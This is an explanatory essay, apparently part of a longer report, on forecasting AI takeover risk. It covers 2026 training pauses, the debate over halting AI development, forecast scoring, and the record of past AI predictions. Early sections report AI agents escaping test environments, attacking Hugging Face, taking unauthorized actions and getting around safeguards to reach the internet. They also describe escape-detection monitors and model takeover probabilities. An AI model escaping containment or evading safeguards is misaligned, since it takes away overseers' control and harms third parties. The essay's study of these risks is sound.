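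Diplomacy was at an early stage by November 2026. The United States and China had agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei (2026) welcomed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. A ban lasting at least a year in both countries needs more steps than either forecast covers, so a probability of about 5% to 10% by the end of 2036 seems easier to defend than 23%.

### Pauses by the developers

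In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, published an open letter asking all developers to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed, but no leading company paused. Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, said the next month that the company was not training GPT-5, but this was because of its schedule rather than the letter.

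Forecasters thought it unlikely that a leading AI company would pause its large training runs. Metaculus' *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing all* asked whether any of the three companies would announce, by the end of 2025, a pause of any length on all training runs above some size for safety reasons. The combined forecast of 81 people stood at 4% in December 2024. A copy of the question on the prediction market Manifold, *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause on large training runs*, was also at 4% in February 2025 and had risen to 12% by May. No company announced such a pause before the deadline.

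Then, in the summer of 2026, the companies' models broke out of their test environments. OpenAI stopped some reinforcement learning for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Mills and Sabin, 2026) reports that Anthropic stopped the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks, along with outside tests of their hacking abilities. Most of this work had resumed by the end of August, though some high-risk training environments stayed closed until staff had reviewed them or installed better monitoring. *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that both companies had also built systems that can stop a task automatically when a model seems to be escaping. These systems stop one run at a time, so they could be triggered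 every day without slowing the field.

In September OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models because an internal model had got around its safeguards and reached the internet (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). On 30 November Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. No incident had prompted this, according to a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). The delay will continue if Anthropic is not satisfied by January.

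Whether a forecaster should have predicted "a pause" depends on the market's rules, and two other markets had looser rules than Metaculus. Kalshi, an American exchange, pays out if xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepMind pauses training or development of *any* model, or any other AI research, for safety reasons. Solflare's *Will any of the major AI companies pause research for safety reasons* put the chance of such a pause before 2027 at 13% in June 2026. Manifold's *Will a major tech company publicly pause or limit AI development* requires a concrete halt, delay or limit, mainly for safety, at a company with a market value over $100 billion or yearly revenue over $50 billion. Three traders put the chance at 25% in May. The table applies all three sets of rules to the events of 2026, ignoring that Metaculus' deadline had already passed.

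| Event in 2026 | Metaculus: all large runs | Kalshi: any model or research | Manifold: major company |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI stops some reinforcement learning, August | No | Yes | Probably |
| Anthropic stops riskier reinforcement learning, disclosed in August | No | Yes | Probably |
| OpenAI delays its most powerful models, September | Arguable | Yes | Probably |
| Anthropic delays pretraining its next model, November | Probably not | Yes | Yes |

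Some entries are marked "probably" because OpenAI and Anthropic were not yet listed on a stock exchange in the summer, and the wording could be read strictly to mean that they had no market value. The Metaculus column is harder to judge. Neither company announced a size above which it would stop all training, but delaying a very large run has nearly the same effect if the company plans only one. OpenAI's September delay comes closest to meeting the Metaculus condition, since it covered several models.

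In June, traders gave a 13% chance to an event that had happened by the end of August. The stricter event, which forecasters had put at 4%, did not happen by its deadline. People underestimated how readily companies would stop a small part of their work after a scare, but there is no similar evidence that they are underestimating the chance of a long halt.

In October traders may have made the opposite mistake. On 10 October, 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026) told investors that this number was too high to ignore. Anthropic disclosed no new pause that month, and the delay it announced on 30 November began in November, so on the public record the answer was no. A lenient judge might have counted any high-risk training environments that were still closed from the summer, so the price means little without the market's rules. The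 price is also a poor guide to the chance of a halt that would matter to chip makers, because a pause of one afternoon could have fitted the same wording.

Developers' pauses are also known only to a few insiders at first, so outsiders are in effect forecasting what companies will announce. Anthropic disclosed its summer halt weeks after it began. Solflare lists a ban on trading by the companies' employees, which is fair but excludes the people who know most.

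### How a halt would change the takeover forecast

The forecaster in the last section whose median date for AGI was 2033 thought there was a 25% chance that AGI would ever lead to takeover. If it did, she thought there was a 50% chance that the takeover would come within three years of AGI. Her probability of takeover by the end of 2036 was about 11%, or 10.7% when calculated year by year. Suppose that if AGI would have arrived after a halt began, the halt delays it by the length of the halt, and that the halt changes nothing else.

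| Length of halt | Takeover by end of 2036, halt from January 2027 | Takeover by end of 2036, halt from January 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.7% | 10.7% |
| Six weeks | 10.6% | 10.6% |
| One year | 9.4% | 9.5% |
| Two years | 8.0% | 8.3% |
| Five years | 3.8% | 4.9% |
| To the end of 2036 | 0% | 3.3% |

The last figure is not zero because AGI might already have arrived by 2029, and the calculation assumes that halting development leaves existing systems running. A six-week delay makes almost no difference, even if every developer takes part. A delay by a single company makes even less difference, because its competitors continue.

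These figures assume full compliance and that developers can't catch up afterwards. If chips and algorithms kept improving during a two-year halt, and companies regained one of the two years once it ended, the result would be 9.4%, the same as for a one-year halt. The figures also overstate the benefit of a halt, because a takeover postponed from 2035 to 2038 counts as avoided.

A halt could have a more lasting benefit if people used the time to make AI safer. If two years of extra work halved the chance that AGI leads to takeover, from 25% to 12.5%, the two-year halt beginning in 2027 would lower the ten-year risk to 4.0%, compared with 8.0% if the halt only caused a delay. The reduction would also last beyond 2036. Most of the argument for slowing down therefore depends on how much safety research could achieve in that time.

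To get an overall forecast, our forecaster has to weight these figures by the chance that the halt happens. If she gives a five-year halt from 2029 a 10% chance, her estimate of takeover risk falls from 10.7% to 10.1% (0.1 × 4.9% + 0.9 × 10.7%). At a 30% chance, it falls to 9.0%. A forecaster who thinks a long ban is unlikely can nearly ignore it when forecasting takeover, but a government deciding whether to impose one would compare 10.7% with 4.9%. This weighting is too simple if bans are most likely when AI looks most dangerous, because a halt would then happen mainly in futures where it reduces the risk most or comes too late.

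### Slow down, stop or carry on

Amodei wants AI development to slow down but not stop. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he wrote that he had changed his mind about speed because AI had begun to accelerate its own development and because a group of agents had pursued a goal with fanatical persistence in the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group with similar faults could take over much of the internet. He still thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive or attack anyone, and studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying bacteria to learn human psychology. Today's models have enough faults to be worth studying, and he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

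Dario Amodei proposes independent evaluators inside each company, speed limits agreed among companies in democracies, and negotiations with China alongside continued export controls. He considers a complete stop "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits of AI are great, and he thinks it can be built safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever concluded otherwise. For now, the company will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve later ones. He suggests that the law should require 60 to 90 days, according to Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*.

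Those who want a full halt think this is far too little. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, likens Amodei's offer to a car slowing from 90 km/h to 85 in fog near the Grand Canyon. If self-improving AI needed six more generations of models to become overwhelmingly capable, as he supposes, a 14-day wait for each would add up to 12 weeks. His comparison assumes that nobody can tell how close the danger is. Amodei would presumably answer that evaluators can partly tell, but that answer is weaker than it was a year ago because METR has had trouble measuring the latest models.

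In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) objects to the length of the delay. He argues that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, so it probably requires an international agreement. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the offer is serious. If negotiations failed, he would resume as slowly as the competition allowed. Amodei's own numbers partly support Lifland's objection. Amodei puts the American lead at rarely more than 6 to 12 months, so the extra "year or two" he hopes for would use up the whole lead unless China also slowed down or export controls widened the gap. But Lifland's plan is also risky, because China might use the pause to catch up and then refuse to sign.

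Neither man thinks companies can solve this alone. In a 2026 report summarised by Fudan University, Anthropic argued that a pause by one laboratory would achieve much less than a verified pause by laboratories in several countries, because competitors would overtake the one that paused. Karpf agrees that competition is dangerous but objects to letting the leading company set the pace for everyone. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the industry needs predictable slowdowns that outsiders can verify, instead of case-by-case decisions.

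Other people oppose any pause. After the 2023 letter, the computer scientist Andrew Ng called a government moratorium terrible policy because officials would be restricting a technology they did not understand. Later that year, the AI researcher Nora Belrose argued in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* that safety research needs the newest models to work on, that development would move to less careful countries, and that progress might leap ahead when the pause ended. The first argument is now weaker, because existing models show more misbehaviour than researchers have managed to explain. The other two are strong objections to a short pause in one country, but much weaker objections to a verified treaty that also covers chips and research.

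The remaining argument is that delaying AI would let people die whom it could have saved. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. If capable AI would save ten million lives a year, each year of delay would lose about 0.12% of the people now alive. Counting only those people, a one-year pause would save more lives in expectation than it lost if it lowered the probability of extinction by more than 0.12 percentage points. Somebody who puts that probability at 10% should favour the pause if they think a year of safety research would remove even a fiftieth of the risk. Somebody who puts it at 0.1% should oppose the pause, since even removing the whole risk would save fewer lives in expectation than the delay would lose.

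## How forecasts are scored, and why ten-year forecasts resist scoring

The case for a pause therefore depends heavily on whether 10% or 0.1% is closer to the truth. One way to choose between two forecasters is to compare their track records, but a single outcome can't show that a forecast of 10% was wrong, because someone who says 10% expects the event to happen sometimes.

Given enough forecasts, a reader can check calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. About seven in ten of the events that a well-calibrated forecaster calls 70% likely will happen. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, compared 85 forecasts of rain with the weather that followed. The forecasters could tell wet periods from dry ones, but they were far too confident of rain. It fell only half the time when they gave it at least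 an 80% chance, and 7% of the time when they gave it less than 20%.

Calibration is not enough by itself. Where it rains on 30% of days, someone who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated and no help in deciding whether to take an umbrella. Brier, who worked at the US Weather Bureau, proposed a score that rewards forecasters both for being calibrated and for telling likely events from unlikely ones. For a yes-or-no question, the usual modern version is

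Brier score = (f − x)²

where f is the stated probability, and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 1. Here are five invented forecasts for one year:

| Event | Forecast | Happened? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A leading company releases a new flagship model | 90% | Yes | 0.01 |
| Congress requires licences for AI models | 10% | No | 0.01 |
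| Chip shares end the year higher | 60% | No | 0.36 |
| An AI system wins a forecasting contest | 70% | Yes | 0.09 |
| A leading company pauses some training | 20% | Yes | 0.64 |
| Average | | | 0.22 |

This forecaster's score is only slightly better than the 0.25 she would have got by answering 50% every time. More than half of her total error comes from the last row. If she had said 0% there, her average would have been 0.29, which is worse than answering 50% every time.

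She also can't expect to gain by misreporting what she thinks. Suppose she believes a pause has a 20% chance. If she says so, she can expect a score of 0.16 (0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04). Saying 0% would raise her expected score to 0.20, and saying 50% would raise it to 0.25. Brier wanted this property because earlier scoring systems had tempted weather forecasters to predict something other than what they expected.

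### One claim and one quiet decade

A claim about AI takeover by the end of 2036 gives us one outcome to score.

| Forecast of takeover | Score if there is no takeover | Score if there is one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.98 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 35% | 0.12 | 0.42 |
| 99% | 0.98 | 0.0001 |

If nothing happens, the 10% forecaster's score is a hundred times the 1% forecaster's, but both scores are nearly perfect. A better comparison uses the probability each gave to a quiet decade. The 1% forecaster gave it 99% and the 10% forecaster gave it 90%, so the outcome favours the 1% forecaster by a factor of only 1.1. A reader who thought them equally credible in 2026 should then favour the 1% forecaster by about 52 to 48. At that rate, it would take more than 30 quiet decades to reach odds of 20 to 1.

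The same reader would lean against the 35% forecaster by 60 to 40, and against the 99% forecaster, who had given what happened only a 1% chance, by 99 to 1. So a decade without a takeover can refute people who were nearly certain of one by 2036, but it can't settle whether 1% or 10% was the better forecast.

How much a quiet decade should change a forecast also depends on whether AGI arrives during it. The undecided forecaster gave a 25% chance to the view that takeover is 90% likely once AGI exists, and a 75% chance to the view that it is 2% likely. If AGI arrives at the end of 2028 and eight years pass without a takeover, the probability she gives the first view should fall from 25% to about 8%, assuming, as earlier, that half of all takeovers would come within three years of AGI. If AGI has not arrived by 2036, that probability should stay at 25%, because both views are about what happens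 after AGI exists. Sceptics could then fairly say that AGI had been slow to arrive, but they could not cite the lack of a takeover as evidence that it is safe.

### The record of long-range forecasts

In Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, Luke Muehlhauser found it hard to learn much from past forecasts of ten years or more. Many were too vague to judge, such as a 1964 forecast that by 2000 automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". Few forecasters had given probabilities. He often could not tell whether the forecasts had been difficult, because there was no simple rule, such as extending a trend, to compare them with. As far as he could tell, nobody involved in even the most prominent forecasting exercises had gone back to check the results.

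Better evidence came later from Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose tournaments first identified superforecasters. His 2024 paper with Karvetski and colleagues, *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, scored forecasts that 13 people made in 1988 and 34 made in 1997. They estimated the chance that each of about 20 countries or groups would test a nuclear weapon and declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast changes to national borders. The table gives the average Brier scores for the 25-year forecasts.

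| Subject | Specialists | Other forecasters | Always giving the base rate | Always saying "no change" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Borders | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.23 |

People beat both simple rules, even though the base-rate rule unfairly used the real frequency of change, which was known only afterward. On nuclear weapons, the specialists gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that went on to declare them and 9% to the rest. Specialist knowledge did not help on borders. Scores got worse on both subjects the further ahead people forecast, but two and a half times as fast on borders.

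This is evidence that some people can forecast some things 25 years ahead. But Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a fair chance, and the nuclear successes depend on only three countries, India, Pakistan and North Korea. Forecasters also had to answer in steps of ten percentage points, and 65% of answers were zero. Someone who thought the risk was 1% and someone who thought it was 4% would both have answered zero, so the study can't show whether anyone can tell such risks apart.

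The question most like AI takeover was whether anyone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. In 1997 the proliferation specialists gave this an average chance of 5% within ten years, and the other forecasters gave it 13%. Nobody used one, so the specialists scored better. If there had been a nuclear war by 2007, they would have scored worse than the others over the 10- and 25-year forecasts, at 0.85 against 0.73 (lower is better). Tetlock and colleagues admit that nobody can know whether the true risk was 5% a year or a billion times smaller. Even at 5% a year, there would have been a 28% chance of 25 years without a nuclear war.

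### Does short-range skill carry over?

If accuracy on ordinary questions carried over to takeover forecasts, we could give more weight to the takeover forecasts of people with good records. Some evidence suggests it might. In the nuclear study, the group that was more accurate over five years also lost accuracy more slowly after that. Muehlhauser reports that in Tetlock's later tournaments, superforecasters were roughly as good at picking the likelier outcome a year before a question closed as they were four months before, while ordinary forecasters did about no better than chance at a year. Tetlock and colleagues argue that anyone who gives a good record no weight must be certain that the future has broken completely with the past.

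Narayanan and Kapoor argue the opposite in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology. They imagine someone with an excellent record of forecasting elections who predicts, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. We would not believe the prediction, because skill at forecasting elections is no evidence of skill at forecasting alien landings. They think extinction from AI is just as far from anything forecasters have been tested on.

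A forecast of AI takeover has several parts. One is how fast AI will improve, and forecasters have track records on that. Nobody has a track record on the later steps, such as whether a very capable AI would try to seize power and whether it would succeed. A good track record is therefore a better reason to trust someone's date for AGI than their probability of takeover once AGI exists.

So far, forecasters' track records haven't helped anyone choose between high and low estimates of long-term risk. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compared people's accuracy on the 38 resolved questions from the 2022 tournament with their estimates of long-term risk, and found correlations close to zero. The most accurate people did not favour either high or low risks, though their skill may still carry over to long-term questions. Dickens (2025), in *Is It So Much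 to Ask*, wanted to adopt a combined forecast of existential risk instead of forming his own, but did not think any of the available ones looked reliable.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that scoring can't expose people who exaggerate small risks. They compare a perfect forecaster with one who is identical except that she never goes below 1%. They calculate that, if true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, each would have to make about a trillion forecasts for us to be 95% sure that the perfect forecaster had the better Brier score. That assumes they answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, about 100,000 would be enough, which is still far more than anyone will make. A forecaster who never went below 10% could be detected after about 800 shared questions. But a person might exaggerate only the risk from AI, and questions about other subjects would not reveal that.

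### When nobody is left to keep score

A forecast of an AI takeover that kills everyone, like a bet on extinction, can be scored only if the event doesn't happen, so the lowest probability always gets the best score. If people survived a takeover, they might still be unable to publish the results.

Researchers have tried to get around this with reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting what other careful forecasters will say. On questions such as the effects of Covid-19 policies, it produced forecasts as good as ordinary scoring did. But if forecasters shared a mistake, reciprocal scoring would reward them for it. As Narayanan and Kapoor point out, the published medians from the 2022 tournament also give future participants an obvious number to copy.

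It is more useful to ask forecasters for probabilities of earlier events that people would survive. Carlsmith's 2021 figures give a 13.5% chance that power-seeking AI would cause over $1 trillion of damage by 2070, two and a half times the chance that humanity would permanently lose power.

Milestones in what AI can do come even sooner. For example, two forecasters could estimate in 2026 how likely AI is to complete month-long projects without supervision by 2029, and say how the outcome would change their forecasts of takeover by 2036.

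| | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the milestone by 2029 | 60% | 20% |
| Chance of takeover if AI reaches it | 15% | 3% |
| Chance of takeover if AI does not | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| Overall chance of takeover | 10% | 1% |

The result favours A by three to one if AI reaches the milestone, and B by two to one if it doesn't. Either result would be much stronger evidence than a quiet decade and would arrive seven years earlier, but it would mostly be evidence about who understands the pace of AI. To test their views of the danger, A and B would also need to forecast something like how often capable models will try to escape human control, and whether people will catch them.

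Some questions of this kind already exist. Sarma and colleagues suggest that people who expect AGI late should reconsider if AI completes software projects lasting several weeks without help, or if it largely automates more than half of AI research. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, and experts gave 9%. If he does, the result will favor the experts by nine to one, but if he doesn't, it will favor the superforecasters only slightly.

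### Warnings that change the outcome

A warning can also help prevent what it predicts. If a forecast of a 10% chance of takeover alarmed governments enough to stop AI development, and no takeover followed, the forecaster might have been right about the danger, but the outcome would look the same if there had never been any. Forecasts can also help bring about what they predict. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at regular intervals. Chip makers adopted it as a target, and Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". Predictions that AGI is near may likewise attract the money and talent that bring it nearer.

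Forecasters can fix this by saying beforehand what their number assumes. The forecaster from the last two sections gives takeover by 2036 a 10.7% chance if nobody halts development, and 4.9% if a five-year halt begins in January 2029. If that halt happens, readers should score only the 4.9%. If she first mentions a halt after it has happened, they have no reason to accept it as an excuse, since anyone can claim that their warning prevented a takeover.

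Scoring should also take near misses into account. Tetlock and colleagues tested how much their results depended on luck by rescoring the forecasts as though Iran had also acquired nuclear weapons, and the specialists kept their advantage. If people narrowly stop a serious attempt by AI to seize control, judges in 2037 could likewise rescore the forecasts as though it had succeeded, provided they had agreed beforehand on what would count as a near miss.

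### What forecasters stand to gain

Experts on a danger have a career interest in making it seem large. Yet the nuclear specialists did not raise the false alarms that Tetlock and colleagues expected from them. When specialists gave a country more than a 50% chance of declaring nuclear weapons, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the other forecasters. But the researchers had promised them anonymity, whereas people who forecast AI takeover usually do so under their own names, in front of employers, donors and journalists.

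Narayanan and Kapoor think these pressures push AI risk estimates up. They argue that a high p(doom) has become a sign of commitment among people who work on AI safety. They also blame the logarithmic score, an alternative to Brier's that Metaculus uses, because it gives an infinite penalty for a 0% forecast of something that then happens. An unsure forecaster might therefore choose the top of her range. This worry is reasonable for most rare disasters but not for extinction, which would leave no one to score the forecast. Low estimates can also be useful, for example to a company that wants to avoid regulation.

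Readers can't see forecasters' motives, but they can check who funded the work. Open Philanthropy supported the reports by Cotra, Davidson and Carlsmith, and helped fund the scoring of Tetlock's old forecasts. Shared funding doesn't make any of this work wrong, but it does make the four projects less independent of one another than they appear. Readers can also check whether a forecaster has published dated probabilities and admitted past misses, and whether people with opposite interests give similar numbers.

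Milestones need the same scrutiny, because companies have an interest in reaching them. OpenAI paid for the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems and solutions. According to Sarma and colleagues, the mathematicians who wrote the problems learned this only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's results. A forecast that depends on a test score should therefore specify a test that the developer can't see in advance and that someone else runs.

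## How AI forecasts made from the 1950s to 2020 turned out

Since the 1950s, people have been predicting when advances in AI will happen, and many of the predicted dates have passed. The best-known forecasts failed badly, and sceptics often cite them as a reason to ignore today's forecasts. The strength of this argument depends on what the forecasters said and on whether the famous failures are typical.

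### The founders

On 14 November 1957 Herbert Simon told operations researchers at a dinner that he and Allen Newell, another founder of AI, expected four developments within ten years. A computer would be the world's chess champion, "unless the rules bar it from competition". Computers would also prove an important new theorem and write music that critics admired, and most theories in psychology would be expressed as computer programs or statements about them.

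None of this had happened by 1967. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, thirty years after the deadline. The prediction about a theorem is harder to judge because people disagree about which theorems are important. In October 1996 a program written by William McCune at Argonne National Laboratory proved the Robbins conjecture, a problem in algebra, after running for eight days. *breakthrough in AI*, an online post from that year, placed the problem on the fringe of mathematics, and on that view the proof did not fulfill the prediction. Computers have also written music that some listeners admire, but most psychologists still don't state their theories as programs.

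The two men were therefore mostly right about what computers would do, but it took at least four times as long as they predicted. They had little evidence. In *Heuristic Problem Solving*, the printed version of the talk, Simon and Newell (1958) admitted that successful programs of the kind they had in mind were "still very few". One could tell the letter A from the letter O, and another played a fair game of checkers. Conversable Economist (2020), a blog that reprints much of the talk, suggests that experts may be so excited by advances in their field that they understate the difficulties. It added in April 2020 that AI was still far from matching the range of human thought. About a month later, OpenAI released GPT-3, the first language model to attract wide attention for its range.

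Simon's most quoted forecast is that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". People usually date it to 1965, but Muehlhauser (2016), who tracked down the original sources of many early forecasts for Open Philanthropy, traces it to 1960. The forecast was wrong whether the deadline was 1980 or 1985. Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because the same passage predicts that people will keep jobs that involve adapting to rough surroundings or dealing with others face to face. But Simon was applying the principle of comparative advantage, by which people keep the work where machines outdo them least, even if machines are better at everything. The passage shows that he didn't expect mass unemployment, but it doesn't weaken his claim about what machines would be able to do.

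A more extreme forecast, attributed to Marvin Minsky of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, may never have been made. In November 1970 *Life* magazine quoted him as saying that in "three to eight years" there would be a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being". Minsky denied having said it and wrote a long rebuttal, and Muehlhauser gives good reasons to believe him. The article misspelled the name of the robot it was about, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and imagined the robot exploring the moon for months when it could barely get down a straight corridor. Minsky did write in 1967 that the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved" within a generation. That forecast was also wrong, if a generation is about thirty years.

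The mathematician I. J. Good, who first described an intelligence explosion, moved his forecast later. In 1962 he guessed that the explosion would come in 1978, 16 years away. By 1970 he expected a machine far cleverer than any person in about 1994, 24 years away, give or take ten.

### Vinge's thirty years

The early forecasters mostly looked forward to capable AI, but Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, thought human extinction was one possible outcome. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he wrote that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that "shortly after, the human era will be ended". He thought neither laws nor physical confinement would prevent the change.

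Vinge's thirty years ended in March 2023, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, which was not superhuman in the sense he meant. But he also gave a range, because a critic had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had already been promising the same thing for thirty years. He said he would "be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030". That range has four years left, and Lifland and Kokotajlo think he will quite likely be right.

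Vinge based his dates on the steady improvement of computer hardware. He said that if he was wrong, this improvement would slow in the early 2000s because hardware design would become too complicated to automate, but it did not slow then. His statement that the human era would end is much harder to check because he gave no test for it.

### Radiologists and drivers

At a conference in Toronto in 2016, Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it "completely obvious" that deep learning would outperform them within five years, though in a fuller version of the remark quoted by The New Republic, he allowed that "it might be 10 years".

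Ten years have now passed, and radiologists are doing very well. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) put their average salary in the United States at $571,000 in 2025. Joshua Gans, an economist who heard Hinton's talk, cites a record 1,208 American training places that year. The Mayo Clinic has increased its radiology staff by 55% since 2016, to 400, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner's prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*.

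Hinton has since conceded that he spoke too broadly and had considered only image analysis. He still thinks he had the direction right, and says AI is making radiologists more efficient and accurate (reported in The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed*). Gans adds that AI reads scans well where someone has collected clean data, which is a minority of cases, and that a person still has to know what to ask it. Hinton had forecast progress on one task and drawn a conclusion about a whole occupation. The researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed in 2023, by contrast, expected the automation of all occupations to come 69 years after the automation of all tasks.

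His advice also did harm. The physician who wrote about it in The New Republic knew a few people who had chosen other careers because of such predictions, and the country now has too few radiologists.

Elon Musk's forecasts for driverless cars failed sooner. In October 2016 Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla, said one of its cars would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. In April 2019 he predicted more than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road in 2020. Neither happened. But driverless taxis did arrive, mostly from Waymo, Google's sister company, which was giving hundreds of thousands of driverless rides a week by 2026. Someone who concluded from Musk's failures in 2020 that driverless taxis were decades away would also have been wrong.

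### Forecasts that were too slow

Experts have also sometimes expected progress to take longer than it did. Go, a board game with far more possible positions than chess, was long a common example of something computers could not do. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the strongest Go programs, told Wired that beating the best players might take another ten years, though he added that he didn't like making predictions. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, in March 2016.

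A survey of AI researchers that year makes a fairer test, because it asked about many milestones before anyone knew which forecasts would look foolish. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares the researchers' dates with what had happened by the time the article appeared in 2023. These are some of the results:

| Milestone | Forecast | Reached |
|---|---|---|
| Write Python code for standard algorithms such as sorting | 2026 | 2021 |
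| Answer open-ended factual questions better than an expert | 2026 | 2022 |
| Give good answers to questions with no definite correct answer | 2026 | 2022 |
| Answer simple factual questions better than an expert | 2021 | 2022 |
| Fold laundry as well as the best humans | Mid-2021 | Not by 2023 |
| Beat the best human players of the video game Angry Birds | 2020 | Not by 2023 |

Most of the tasks that AI could do earlier than forecast are ones a language model can do, and in 2016 hardly anyone expected one kind of system to do them all. Language models helped less with laundry and Angry Birds. The researchers did not foresee which method would work, and they predicted dates that were too late for the tasks it suited, so they weren't simply too optimistic or too pessimistic about AI.

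### Ninety-five predictions

Individual cases can support almost any view of forecasters, so a larger collection is more useful. Two researchers at the Singularity Institute, later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compiled the best-known one by searching the literature. They found 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities. Armstrong and Sotala (2012) analysed the predictions in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*.

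Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year, using the midpoint of a range or the year the forecaster gave a 50% chance. He did not adjust the dates of predictions about AI slightly below human level or far above it. The dates varied widely, and experts often differed by fifty years. The most common prediction was that AI was 16 to 25 years away, which accounted for 21 of the 62 predictions classed as expert and 13 of the other 33. Fifteen predictions had already failed, and their waiting times were similarly spread. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts did no better than anyone else, and that recent forecasts probably had the same faults as the failed ones.

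They also tested a popular joke that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying. The forecasts did not fit this pattern, since only 12 of 55 forecasters chose a date within five years of their own expected death.

They argued that experts learn to judge well when they quickly find out whether they were right, and that the forecasts were poor because nobody forecasting human-level AI had ever had such feedback. They also distinguished progress that comes from steady work, which people can often predict, from progress that needs a new idea. For example, they thought nobody could predict when the Riemann hypothesis would be proved, because a proof needs a new idea.

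### The mistake in the spreadsheet

The finding about experts came from an error. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, pointed out that the published data had no column recording who was an expert. Another column recorded how each prediction was made, and one possible entry was "expert authority", meaning that the forecaster had relied on an expert's intuition, either their own or somebody else's. That label appeared on 62 predictions, the same number as the supposed experts. Several people, including Good and the futurist Ray Kurzweil, were in both the expert and non-expert groups because they had given reasons on one occasion and not on another. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the mistake.

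Armstrong then repeated the analysis with the forecasters sorted by occupation, according to AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* AI Impacts, the research group to which Grace belonged, had also removed duplicates and entries that were not really about general AI, which left 65 predictions. The last column below comes from AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* and uses only forecasts made since 2000.

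| Forecasters | AI 10–25 years away | AI over 75 years away | Median date, forecasts since 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on general AI | 54% | 8% | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 2051 |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% | About 2030 |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% | 2101 |

The groups' forecasts do differ by decades, though some groups contain only a handful of people. Researchers working on general AI may have chosen that work because they already thought it would succeed soon, so the difference doesn't show that they knew more. AI Impacts also found that people who volunteered a forecast in public gave dates roughly ten years earlier than similar people who answered surveys, presumably because people who think AI is a century away rarely write articles to say so.

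AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* gives another reason the comparison with failed predictions was misleading. Suppose that in 1990, 2000 and 2010, equal numbers of people said AI was 10, 20 and 30 years away. By 2015, the 10-year forecasts from 1990 and 2000 and the 20-year forecasts from 1990 would have failed, but none of the 30-year forecasts, which make up a third of the total, would have. Failed forecasts should therefore have shorter time horizons than the rest even if people's forecasting habits never change. If the two groups have similar time horizons, habits must have changed, which is nearly the opposite of what Armstrong and Sotala inferred.

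Predictions made before and after 2000 put AI about the same number of years away, which suggests that forecasters were not learning much from events. The exceptions were the six predictions made before 1980, which all gave unusually early dates.

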